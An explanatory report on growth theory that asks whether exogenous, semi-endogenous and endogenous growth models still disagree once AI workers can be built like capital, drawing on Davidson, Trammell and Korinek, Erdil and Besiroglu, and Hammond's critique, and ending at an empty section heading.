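# Does the choice of growth model still matter if AI workers can be built like capital?

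## Growth models and what it means for labor to be accumulable

Growth theory is the study of why economic output rises over decades and centuries, and why it has risen much faster in some periods than in others. Its models are small systems of equations that relate the output of a country, or of the world, to the machines, workers and knowledge used to produce it, and describe how each of those inputs changes over time. Economists built most of these models to explain the past. More recently, some have used them to study what would happen to growth if artificial intelligence (AI) came to do the work that people do now.

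Forecasts based on past growth differ greatly depending on which trend is extended. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) notes that output per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years. Over a much longer period, growth has accelerated. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) cites a series in which the world economy's annual growth rate passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE. The rate took until 1400 to become ten times as high, at 0.3%, but only about another 500 years to reach 3%. Extending the American trend to 2100 gives a richer version of the present, while extending the longer trend gives growth above 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth", within a few decades. Choosing between these forecasts requires a theory of what produced the two trends.

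### Machines, workers and ideas

Every growth model contains a production function, a rule that gives the output from any combination of inputs. A simple one is

Y = A × √(K × L)

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is the quantity of labor and A is the level of technology. With 100 machines, 100 workers and technology at 1, output is 100 units. The square root gives machines and workers equal weight, which keeps the arithmetic easy. Capital's actual share of income in developed countries has been about a third, according to Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey for readers outside economics, so a realistic formula would give machines less weight.

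With the same 100 workers, a second hundred machines raises output to 141, or 0.41 units for each added machine. Two hundred more raise it to 200, or only 0.29 units each. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Davidson explains that the workers become fully occupied running the machines that already exist.

Diminishing returns limit how far investment can raise output. Suppose an economy starts with 100 machines and produces 100 units of output a year. Each year it spends 30% of its output on new machines, which take one unit of output each to build, and 10% of its machines wear out. In the first year it gains 30 machines and loses 10, so capital grows by 20%. By the time it has 900 machines, output has risen only to 300 units. It then builds 90 machines a year, just enough to replace the 90 that wear out, so growth stops.

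If the economy instead doubles both workers and machines, to 200 of each, output also doubles to 200, because the economy can build a copy of every factory and staff it in the same way. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The copied factory doesn't need new ideas, because ideas are "non-rival", a term that the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everyone else. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but programmers need to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. If technology doubles along with machines and workers, output rises from 100 to 400. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, because doubling every input more than doubles output.

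### Four families of model

The families differ in how they explain the growth of A. In an exogenous growth model, the economist assumes a growth rate for A, such as 2% a year. Technology keeps raising the ceiling on investment. In the example above, doubling A raises the ceiling from 300 units to 1,200. Most of the papers Davidson found that project world output to 2100 use exogenous growth models, and they often take the number of workers from United Nations population projections. Such a model can describe steady growth, but it doesn't explain why technology grows at one rate rather than another.

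The remaining families attribute technology to research. One equation covers most of the differences among them:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × R^λ

Here R is research input, usually the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures the gain from parallel research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast; if λ is one half, they make it grow only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures research difficulty. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that a given number of researchers can achieve. If β is 0, the next 1% improvement is as easy to find as the last one. (Many papers write the equation with an exponent φ, which equals 1 − β.)

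In a semi-endogenous growth model, β is above zero, so research gets harder as technology advances. Growth can hold steady only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research input. If λ and β are both 1, a research workforce that grows by 1% a year produces 1% annual growth in technology. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls toward zero. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research input rises permanently by 1%. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a shorter and more technical version of their survey, cite an estimate of about one third for this ratio.

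The model is called "semi-endogenous" because people inside it do the research that drives growth, but the supply of researchers ultimately depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

A fully endogenous growth model doesn't need that outside source, because constant research effort sustains constant growth. The first wave of these models appeared around 1990, in the work of Romer, of Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. In their simplest form β is 0 and λ is 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out that because populations have been growing, these models imply that growth in income per person should itself have risen exponentially, which did not happen in the twentieth century. Computer chips don't fit the models either. According to Jones (2021), doubling the density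 of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort by 2010 as it had in the early 1970s. In a first-wave model, that increase in effort would have made density grow 18 times as fast, but its growth stayed at about 35% a year.

Second-wave endogenous models, from the late 1990s, keep β at zero and explain in another way why growth has not accelerated. When the population grows, firms develop more products, and researchers spread out over them. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, or ten per product. If the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products, which is still ten per product, so each product improves no faster than before. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, explains that firms in these models develop new products because an innovator needs a monopoly on something to recover the cost of developing it. People gain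 from the wider choice of goods, but a larger population does not keep raising the growth rate.

Jones showed in 1998 that this works only if the number of products grows in exact proportion to the population. If products grow more slowly than the population, research effort per product rises and the unwanted acceleration returns. If they grow faster, effort per product falls toward zero and growth comes to depend on population growth, much as in a semi-endogenous model. In one of the original second-wave models, by Alwyn Young, extra researchers on a single product soon contribute almost nothing, which Trammell and Korinek treat as roughly equivalent to a λ of zero.

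The label "fully endogenous" can be confusing because some writers on very long-run growth, including Davidson, also use it for models in which every input, usually except land, responds to output. In these models, even population depends on output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses the label in this sense for a model in which each technical advance makes the next one harder. Under the more common definition, that increasing difficulty makes a model semi-endogenous. Romer's 1990 model, the standard example of a fully endogenous model, is only "partially endogenous" in Roodman's scheme because its labor force is fixed.

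### How labor stopped being accumulable

An input is accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable in every growth model, since people can always invest part of what they produce. For most of history labor was accumulable too. When food was scarce, more output meant that more children survived and grew up to work.

The economy with 100 machines and 100 workers still invests 30 of its 100 units of output, but now half goes into machines and half into feeding and raising new workers, at one unit apiece. A tenth of each stock disappears every year, so the economy gains 15 machines and 15 workers, loses 10 of each, and grows by 5%. The number of machines per worker stays the same, so diminishing returns never set in, and the economy keeps growing by 5% a year without any improvement in technology.

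When labor is accumulable, a single improvement in technology can also raise the growth rate permanently, not just the level of output. If A doubles, the same economy grows by 20% a year instead of 5%. With a fixed workforce, that doubling raised the ceiling on output from 300 to 1,200, and growth then stopped again.

Economists summarize this with the exponent on accumulable inputs, α, which is the percentage rise in output when all accumulable inputs other than technology rise by 1%. In the example, α is one half when only machines are accumulable and 1 when workers are too. When α reaches 1, even slow technological progress makes growth accelerate.

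People also produce ideas. More ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people find more ideas. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop, and several well-known models of the very long run use it to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years. Roodman's analysis suggests that we should expect acceleration under these conditions. When every input in such a model responds to output, the inputs typically either shrink or grow ever faster. Steady growth almost never happens unless the economist assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate set outside the model.

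The loop broke in about 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Higher output then produced richer and better-educated people instead of more people. Roodman follows a common explanation that advancing technology raised the demand for skills, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while incomes rose severalfold. Worldwide, births per woman halved from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

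Capital and technology remained accumulable after 1880. In Davidson's account, though, the feedback through those two alone was too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of research, so growth stopped accelerating and settled at a roughly constant rate. The number of researchers kept rising, but for reasons other than the old feedback loop. Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to more schooling, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of people in research. None of these three trends can continue forever, so Jones thinks growth could slow markedly.

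### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating growth" covers more than one pattern, and the differences matter in forecasts that span several decades. Under exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, so every doubling of output takes the same time. Under double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, for example by doubling every 40 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with output, and in the simplest case each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table shows how many years output takes to reach various multiples of its starting level if the first doubling takes 40 years in each case.

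| Pattern | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | never |
| Double-exponential | 40 | 63 | 80 | 93 | 103 | never |
| Hyperbolic | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 77.5 | year 80 |

After 60 years, the two accelerating patterns would be barely distinguishable. Twenty years later, one economy has grown eightfold, while the equations for the other give it an infinite size.

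Trammell and Korinek regard infinite output as physically impossible, and they add that even exponential growth cannot go on forever. They do take seriously a path that resembles one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or some other limit binds. Hyperbolic growth is also different from explosive growth. A hyperbolic curve can stay nearly flat for thousands of years, and an economy that grew at a constant 35% a year would be explosive by Davidson's definition without accelerating.

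### Different models, the same data

The historical record has not settled the argument about growth because different models can fit the available data about equally well. This problem, called observational equivalence, arises in two places.

Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found that it described most of the data well, even though it put the median date for infinite output at 2047. But *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) described an even longer series reasonably well with a combination of three exponential modes of growth, and no such combination reaches infinite output in finite time. A small change in the mathematics can determine whether a model does. In 1988 Ronald Lee published a model in which population and technology reinforce each other along double-exponential paths. In 1993 Michael Kremer adapted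 it to use a more conventional production function, which restored the possibility of infinite output in finite time. Other models contain the ideas feedback loop but add a fall in fertility once the economy matures, so growth accelerates through most of history and then levels off.

The estimates for ancient times are also very uncertain, and a commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online essay about this evidence, complains that people in the debate rarely compare quality of fit systematically. Jones observes that Kremer's population data, which go back a million years, are consistent with both first-wave and semi-endogenous models, so even this long record can't distinguish between the two.

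The other equivalence is that semi-endogenous and second-wave models can both explain why the growth rate did not rise in the twentieth century even though research effort grew many times over. In semi-endogenous models, ideas become harder to find, while in second-wave models, researchers are spread over more products. Economists have tried to test one explanation against the other but have not yet persuaded everyone.

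In a forecast without advanced AI, the choice among these models matters. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century. In a semi-endogenous model, growth in income per person should then slow too, while in a second-wave model it can continue without population growth. The hyperbolic curve becomes a much less reliable guide to the future, because it assumes that higher output still leads to more people.

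AI could make labor accumulable again. The amount of AI labor, meaning work that AI systems do in place of people, depends on how much computing hardware there is and how efficient its software is. An economy can increase both by investing its output, much as it adds machines. Davidson describes the result as a new version of the old loop, with AI systems where people used to be, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) raises the possibility that AI could revive the increasing returns behind past acceleration. If that happens, does a forecast still depend on which curve best fits the last ten thousand years of growth, or on which theory best explains the last hundred?

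## The case that the main models agree once AI labor can be accumulated

People who have added AI labor to the standard growth models mostly conclude that the choice of model then matters much less. Davidson asks readers to imagine that Google announces robots that can do any task a human worker can, for less money. An economy could then expand its workforce by building more robots. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at the forecasting organization Epoch AI, argue more generally in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that standard growth models consistently imply explosive growth if AI can do most or all human work. They say this holds whether technology improves by itself or through research. Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their survey, find that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions.

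The argument depends on labor being both the input that contributes most to output and the one that investment cannot expand. Erdil and Besiroglu contrast AI with fusion power. Fusion would be valuable, but they don't expect it to change the growth rate much, because people can already invest in more energy. A technology that let investment expand the supply of labor would remove the constraint that holds growth down in most of the models.

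### Production without diminishing returns

In the exogenous growth model, AI workers would have the same effect on the small economy with 100 machines and 100 workers as accumulable human labor did. If an AI worker costs one unit of output, the same as a machine, the economy again grows by 5% a year without any improvement in technology.

We can then count machines and AI workers together as one stock, K, and write

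Y = A × K

which gives this family of models its name, "AK". Trammell and Korinek point out that A has a concrete meaning here. It is the number of new machines that one machine could produce in a year. In the example A is one half, because a combined stock of 200 produces 100 units. The stock grows at the investment rate of 30% times A, minus the 10% that wears out each year:

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 5% a year

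Cheaper AI workers would raise A, which would raise the growth rate. Whether this exponential growth is fast enough to count as explosive therefore depends on how much an AI worker costs.

If technology improves by 2% a year, as in a typical exogenous model, output grows by about 7% in the first year: 5% from the larger stock and 2% from better technology. After 35 years A has doubled, and output grows by 22% a year. Growth passes Davidson's 30% threshold about 11 years later and exceeds 50% by year 70. Output grows double-exponentially because each improvement in technology lets the machines and AI workers reproduce faster.

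People might respond to such wealth by saving less of their income. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about people's preferences, saving cannot fall quickly enough to stop the acceleration. Saving could fall that quickly only if people's unwillingness to postpone consumption increased without limit as they grew richer.

AI also doesn't have to replace people perfectly, as long as σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, rises above 1. Suppose the economy keeps its 100 human workers and adds machines until it has a million. Under the square-root formula, where σ is exactly 1, output reaches 10,000 units, and output per machine falls from 1 unit to 0.01. If σ is 2 and the economy starts from the same point, a million machines produce about 255,000 units, and output per machine never falls below a quarter of a unit. The economy ends up behaving like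 the AK model even though people and machines still do somewhat different things. Trammell and Korinek report that σ is at most 1 today, so AI would have to raise it.

### When research gets harder

The semi-endogenous model is a harder test, because the AI economy has to produce researchers faster than good ideas run out. Two equations describe the contest:

Y = A × K^α

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × R^λ

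K again includes machines and AI workers. R is research input, which the economy can now buy. If it spends a fixed share of output on research, R grows as fast as Y.

Suppose that technology has been growing steadily and advances by another 1%. Output rises by 1% directly. The economy invests part of the extra output, so in time K also rises by 1%, which adds α% to output. That pays for α% more K, which adds α × α%, and so on. The rounds add up to

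1 + α + α² + α³ + … = 1/(1 − α)

so each 1% advance in technology eventually raises output, and therefore research input, by 1/(1 − α) percent.

The same 1% advance makes research harder. It reduces the term A^(−β) by β percent, and to make up for that, research input has to rise by β/λ percent. Growth accelerates if the economy supplies more research input than this:

1/(1 − α) > β/λ

Turning both sides over gives λ/β > 1 − α, or

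λ/β + α > 1

If the two terms sum to exactly 1, growth is exponential. If they sum to less than 1, growth fades unless the population grows. If they sum to more than 1, growth is hyperbolic. Substituting the first result into the research equation shows that the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ/(1 − α) − β). This exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises.

Trammell and Korinek derive the condition in nearly this way. The derivation assumes that capital keeps pace with output, but capital lags behind when growth is speeding up. Erdil and Besiroglu prove the same inequality without that assumption.

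They use 0.32 for λ/β, an estimate for the United States by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each 1% advance in technology makes research harder, and the economy needs 3.1% more research input to keep technology growing at the same rate. If α is 0.5, the economy supplies only 2% more and growth fades. If α is 0.68, it supplies exactly the 3.1% it needs. If α is 0.9, it supplies 10% more, over three times what it needs.

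An α of 0.68 is a low threshold, because it means that doubling every machine and every AI worker raises output by only 60%. If the economy can copy its factories, workers included, α should be 1. Today α is only about a third, because machines can be accumulated but people can't. The sum is then about 0.65, which is consistent with Davidson's view that capital and technology alone could not keep growth accelerating after the demographic transition.

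When α is 1, successive rounds of reinvestment don't shrink, so growth can continue without research. Any contribution from research, however small, then makes growth accelerate, which is why Trammell and Korinek find hyperbolic growth whatever the value of β.

The symbols differ between works. Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for research difficulty, which this report calls β. In their main text they use β for the exponent on accumulable inputs, which this report calls α, so their condition appears as λ/φ + β > 1. In their appendix it becomes r + d > 1, where r is the returns to research and d is this report's α. Davidson uses φ in its more common sense of 1 − β, where β is research difficulty, so a φ of −2.1 in that work is a research difficulty of 3.1.

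Erdil and Besiroglu prove that growth is hyperbolic, although they call it explosive. Their proof also gives a formula for how fast growth accelerates. With α and λ both at 1 and λ/β at 0.32, the long-run growth rate rises in proportion to output to the power 0.24, so output has to grow tenfold to raise the growth rate by about three quarters. An economy on this path that began growing at 5% a year would take nearly 70 years to reach 30%, and by then its output would be roughly a thousand times larger. A forecast of explosive growth this century therefore requires fast initial growth as well as the inequality, and the initial growth rate again depends on the cost of AI workers.

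### First-wave models and models without research

A first-wave endogenous model meets the condition much more easily, because its β is 0. Once investment can produce researchers, growth is hyperbolic at any value of α, including today's, which is about a third. Automating research would be enough, even if people kept doing all their present work in production. But this model fits the twentieth century badly, so its agreement with the others adds little to the case.

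Davidson also finds that growth accelerates in two more models, where it comes from accumulation rather than research. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, workers learn by using new equipment, so their productivity rises with the total stock of capital. This effect is too weak to sustain growth in income per person unless the workforce also grows. If AI can replace workers, doubling both machines and workers already doubles output, and learning raises output further, so growth becomes hyperbolic. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, people build up skills. If the skills of AI workers kept improving at a steady rate, growth would accelerate here too. But Davidson notes that with a fixed input such as land, the growth rate would rise only once instead of continuing to increase.

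| Model | Growth today | Growth with AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous, fixed technology | Stops when investment only replaces what wears out | Exponential, and fast if AI workers are cheap |
| Exogenous, steadily improving technology | Exponential | Double-exponential |
| Arrow's learning by doing | Income per person grows only while the workforce grows | Hyperbolic |
| Lucas's accumulation of skills | Exponential | Double-exponential, or faster exponential growth if an input such as land is fixed |
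| Semi-endogenous | Exponential while the number of researchers grows exponentially, then slowing | Hyperbolic if λ/β + α is above 1 |
| First-wave endogenous | Exponential with a constant number of researchers, faster with more | Hyperbolic at any α |

Second-wave endogenous models are the main family for which the result is in dispute.

The right-hand column contains three different curves, so the models agree less than the phrase "explosive growth" suggests. In all of them growth would be much faster than it is now, and in most it would keep speeding up. Over a few decades, the difference between double-exponential and hyperbolic growth may be too small to matter to a forecaster. The starting rate, which growth theory does not determine, matters more.

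### What the argument assumes

The most demanding assumption is that AI can replace people almost completely, in both production and research. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy that automates only its research and still needs people to make things. In the semi-endogenous model, growth becomes hyperbolic only if λ/β is above 1, which is about three times the estimate for the whole economy. At their value of one third, and with a population that grows by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Growth could still be much faster for a while as computing power poured into research. Automating production alone has a much larger lasting effect, because machines that can make more machines can keep the economy growing without a stream of new ideas.

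Automating only the production of capital goods might be enough for part of the result. If AI could replace people in making chips, robots and power stations, the stock of capital could grow very fast by itself. But Trammell and Korinek note that if making consumer goods still needed human labor that capital could not easily replace, consumption would remain limited by how productive those workers became.

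The argument also assumes that the economy can turn output into new AI workers without long delays. Erdil and Besiroglu tested this by making investment respond gradually to changes in saving, and found that a lag of a few years lowers the growth rate only slightly. They also assume that returns to research, which economists have measured with human researchers, would be about the same for AI.

The models' agreement would be more persuasive if they were independent. They share one production function, in which doubling all the physical inputs doubles output, and they differ mainly in how they explain technology. Once AI labor can be accumulated, that shared assumption largely determines the results, so their similarity is not very surprising. No one has been able to test the semi-endogenous model in an economy with accumulable labor, either. Davidson gives a 75% probability that population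 growth ultimately explains the recent period of steady growth, but acknowledges that labor was not accumulable during that period and that this is a reason to doubt what the model implies for an economy where it is.

### Hammond's objection

Samuel Hammond thinks the modelers assumed the result from the start. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, he calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence" of a knife-edge in the AK model, meaning a condition that holds only if some quantity has one exact value. In the AK model with fixed technology, that quantity is α. If α is exactly 1, growth continues forever. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually stop growth, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity.

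Hammond is right that the conclusion follows quickly from the assumption, and about the mathematics of the AK model. But the forecast of explosive growth does not require α to be exactly 1. Suppose that land and other fixed inputs bring α down to 0.95. In an exogenous model, the long-run growth rate is then the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α, or 20 times as high. If technology improves by 2% a year, output eventually grows by 40% a year. That growth is exponential, as Hammond says it should be, but it is also explosive. Trammell and Korinek call the difference a technicality when α is near 1.

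In the semi-endogenous model, growth is hyperbolic for any α above 0.68, while steady exponential growth requires an exact value. Davidson makes a similar point about growth theory in general. Marvin Frankel's 1962 AK model produced steady growth by assuming that doubling capital per worker exactly doubles each worker's productivity, and nobody has given a good reason why it should exactly double. Robert Solow, who developed the standard exogenous model, remarked that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck. The α of 1 in the argument about AI is better justified, because it follows from copying factories.

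Hammond has a more specific objection to the figure of 0.68, which relies on returns to research of 0.32. Hammond expects those returns to fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough, and compares this to Qatar, where migrants are in nearly unlimited supply and one more worker adds very little. This could happen, and the semi-endogenous case for hyperbolic growth would then need an α close to 1, though not exactly 1. With an α of 0.95, any returns to research above 0.05 would be enough, so growth would still be hyperbolic even if the estimate of 0.32 were six times too high. The Qatari example is also weaker than it looks, because Qatar adds workers faster than it adds everything they work with, whereas in these models investment adds machines and AI workers together.

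Hammond also doubts that technology improves exponentially, citing Thomas Philippon's finding that it rises by roughly constant amounts, which get larger after inventions such as electricity. In an AK economy, growth depends on the level of A, so adding a constant amount to A each year would still raise the growth rate every year, though more slowly than exponential improvement would. The objection is stronger when α is below 1, because output growth would eventually fall toward zero along with the percentage growth of technology.

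The last part of the critique concerns demand. Hammond argues that people, the final consumers, have limited time and senses for consuming. The comedian Jay Leno owns far more cars than he can drive, so the cars are closer to savings than to consumption. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, Hammond expects that production would exceed consumption and profits would collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu answer a related worry by pointing to existing inequality. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without requiring new kinds of goods. People could therefore consume far more before running out of things to buy, although some of what the rich pay for, such as land in the best places, cannot be multiplied. Erdil and Besiroglu also care about an economy's physical capabilities, including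 in war, and these could grow explosively even if measured output did not.

In the essay, Hammond forecasts that AI will bring a temporary speed-up in growth that "could be quite dramatic", after which growth will settle at a rate somewhat higher than today's. Hammond struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

### Infinite output

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a particular date, which no economy can do. Solow thought that a model implying a quantity will pass any limit before Christmas is very different from one implying it will do so eventually. Some critics conclude that a model that reaches infinity on a particular date must also be wrong about the years before it.

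Davidson replies that scientists routinely use theories that fail outside a certain range. Newton's mechanics works very well for cars even though it breaks down near the speed of light. The growth equations would fail because the economy would run into physical limits, but this doesn't show that the limits are close. The objection also doesn't apply to every model. In the exogenous model with AI labor, the growth rate rises without end, but output is finite on every date.

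This reply is convincing as a defense of the mathematics, but less so as a defense of the 30% forecast, because an economy might reach its limits before it reached that growth rate. The risk depends on how growth begins. If AI workers are cheap enough, growth can jump to 30% almost at once, while output is still close to its present size. An economy that starts at 5% growth and relies on research to speed it up has to grow about a thousandfold first, and shortages of land or energy could stop it on the way.

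### How likely the proponents thought it was

None of these writers thinks the models settle the question. In 2021 Davidson put the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30%, and the probability that explosive growth would follow if it did at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives Davidson's lower bound of "more than 10%" for explosive growth by 2100. Davidson's own estimate was about 30%.

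That was far above what most experts expected. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. The survey included a reminder of growth rates since 1900 but nothing about advanced AI or the longer history of acceleration, so it is hard to know what the experts would have thought of the argument.

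In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) if AI that can do most or all economic tasks arrives this century. They called estimates below 20% unreasonably low, but advised against high confidence because the forecast applies growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them, and because regulation or scarce inputs might hold growth back.

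Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities of their own, but they report that by 2025 the median forecast for human-level AI on the prediction platform Metaculus was 2033. That forecast makes Davidson's 30% probability that the technology would arrive look low, though it isn't evidence about whether explosive growth would follow.

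## The case that the choice of model still matters

Most forecasts of growth with AI leave out second-wave endogenous models. *Explosive growth from AI automation* bases its argument on semi-endogenous and exogenous models. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell worries that people who forecast the effects of AI have relied too much on the semi-endogenous view, partly because its main proponent, Jones, also happens to be interested in AI. Trammell still thinks the growing difficulty of finding ideas explains most of the long decline in progress per researcher. But many growth theorists prefer the second-wave explanation, and if they are right, a huge number of AI researchers might not make technology improve much faster.

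Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, write the competing theories as special cases of one equation. With β and λ as before, it is

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × (R/N)^λ

where N is the number of products, so R/N is research input per product. In a semi-endogenous model, β is above 0 and N doesn't grow. In a second-wave model, β is 0 and N grows as fast as the population. Ha and Howitt call second-wave models "Schumpeterian", after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who made famous the idea that new products and firms destroy old ones.

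AI could raise R many times over. But in a second-wave model, technology still won't accelerate if N rises by the same factor, if extra researchers on the same product achieve almost nothing, or if paying for them is unprofitable.

### More researchers, more products

In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) argued that a larger market encourages inventors to solve the same problem in more ways, and that each solution then needs its own research to keep improving. He took the idea of spreading research over more products from Seabury Gilfillan, who studied the history of merchant ships in the 1930s and noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways at about the same time. For example, Gilfillan found 20 different mechanisms in a 1901 book that did the same job as the one James Watt used to guide the piston rod in his steam engine.

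Suppose that in the earlier economy with 1,000 researchers and 100 products, each product earns just enough to pay for its ten researchers. AI then doubles both the workforce and total sales. If there were still only 100 products, each would earn twice what its ten researchers cost. Those profits attract new firms with their own products, and sales per product fall until each product again earns just enough to pay for ten researchers. The economy ends up with 200 products, each improving at the same rate as before.

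In Young's model, the existing firms don't use the extra profit to improve their products faster. Each firm chooses its rate of improvement by comparing the percentage rise in research costs with the percentage rise in sales, and neither depends on the size of the market. Consumers gain from the wider choice, but more AI researchers don't lead to faster progress on any product, and hyperbolic growth would require that feedback.

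This result depends on why the number of products, N, grows. In the original models, people are the workers, the customers and the founders of new firms, so it hardly matters which role determines N. Ha and Howitt note that N could depend on anything that grows in line with population in the long run, including the size of the economy adjusted for productivity. With AI labor, these measures would no longer grow together. If N follows total sales or the total workforce, research stays spread out across products. If N follows the number of human buyers or founders, every additional AI researcher raises research per product, R/N. The model then behaves like a first-wave model, in which growth is hyperbolic at any α.

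### A ceiling on how fast one product can improve

Young's model also contains steeply diminishing returns to research on a single product. The labor needed for an improvement rises exponentially with the size of the improvement, so each doubling of a research team adds the same amount to the improvement it can make. If ten researchers can make the next version of a product 20% better and each doubling adds five percentage points, twenty researchers can make it 25% better. Making it 70% better takes ten doublings, or about 10,000 researchers.

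A larger team always achieves a little more in Young's formula, so strictly speaking there is no maximum. Trammell and Korinek describe a version with a true ceiling, in which more research brings the growth rate of technology closer to a maximum it can never exceed. One reason could be that researchers have to run some experiments one after another, because each depends on the result of the last. Trammell finds this fairly plausible. Perhaps no research team, "however large or brilliant", could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

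If there is a ceiling on how fast technology can grow, it no longer matters whether the number of products keeps up with the number of researchers. If AI automated only research, technology's growth rate would approach the ceiling sooner and then stay there, so a billion AI researchers might achieve hardly more than a million would.

### Monopolies that end too soon

Other second-wave models rely on creative destruction, in which an innovator earns monopoly profits only until a rival develops something better. Suppose an innovation costs 100 to develop and earns 20 a year. Ignoring interest, the monopoly has to last five years to repay its cost. If AI labs began producing a better version every year, each innovator would earn only 20 and so lose 80. Investors would cut research spending until innovations again arrived about five years apart, even if there were plenty of computers to do more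 research.

Trammell and Korinek point out that many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research, which amounts to assuming that research is fully automated. This assumption does not lead to explosive growth in these models because research is limited by expected profits rather than by a shortage of researchers. Automation can even reduce growth. In a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only one. Faster progress in that stage shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other, so firms invest less.

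Creative destruction is probably a weaker limit on AI than a ceiling. If AI cut the cost of the innovation in the example from 100 to 20, a one-year monopoly would pay for it. Growth stays constant only if the cost of innovating keeps rising in line with the profits. A government that wanted faster growth could also fund the research directly, whereas no amount of funding would raise a true ceiling. Trammell and Korinek accept that explosive growth is technologically possible in many of these models and that only the incentives prevent it.

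### Full automation with technology growing at 2% a year

Suppose one of these limits holds the growth of technology at 2% a year, but AI can do all the work in production. Trammell and Korinek point out that this is the exogenous model with AI labor again, so output grows double-exponentially and its growth rate rises by 2% of itself each year. If output growth starts at 10%, it reaches about 10.2% after one year, 20% after about 35 years, when the level of technology, A, has doubled, and 30% after about 55 years, when A has tripled. The calculation leaves out any gain from a wider range of products, which would add to growth.

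The semi-endogenous model also predicts acceleration, but sooner. With α and λ at 1 and returns to research of 0.32, an economy that starts at 10% growth reaches 20% after about 21 years and 30% after about 28. Technology improves by 2.4% a year at the start, only slightly faster than in the other example, and by about 7% a year when output growth reaches 30%.

The table shows how long each economy takes to reach 30% growth from different starting rates, and how many times larger its output has become by then.

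| Growth at the start | Technology held at 2% a year: time to 30% growth | Output by then | Semi-endogenous: time to 30% growth | Output by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 years | 270,000 times larger | 69 years | over 1,000 times larger |
| 10% | 55 years | 22,000 times larger | 28 years | 90 times larger |
| 20% | 20 years | 150 times larger | 7 years | 5 times larger |

The starting rate affects the date when growth reaches 30% more than the choice of theory does. Raising the starting rate from 5% to 20% brings that date forward by 60 to 70 years, while switching theories changes it by 13 to 27 years.

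The theories differ much more in how large the economy has to become before it grows that fast. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. At today's energy use per unit of output, an economy 22,000 times larger would need about four times all of that sunlight, while one 90 times larger would need less than 2% of it. Energy use per unit of output could fall a long way, so this doesn't rule out a 22,000-fold expansion. But an economy that has to expand that much is much more likely to run into physical limits before it reaches 30% growth, so the choice of theory could determine whether explosive growth happens at all.

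The 2% figure is also only an assumption. It is roughly how fast technology improves today, and the fastest possible rate could be higher. If AI research raised technology growth to a ceiling of 4% a year, an economy initially growing 10% a year would reach 30% growth after 27 years, about as soon as in the semi-endogenous model.

### What the statistical tests have found

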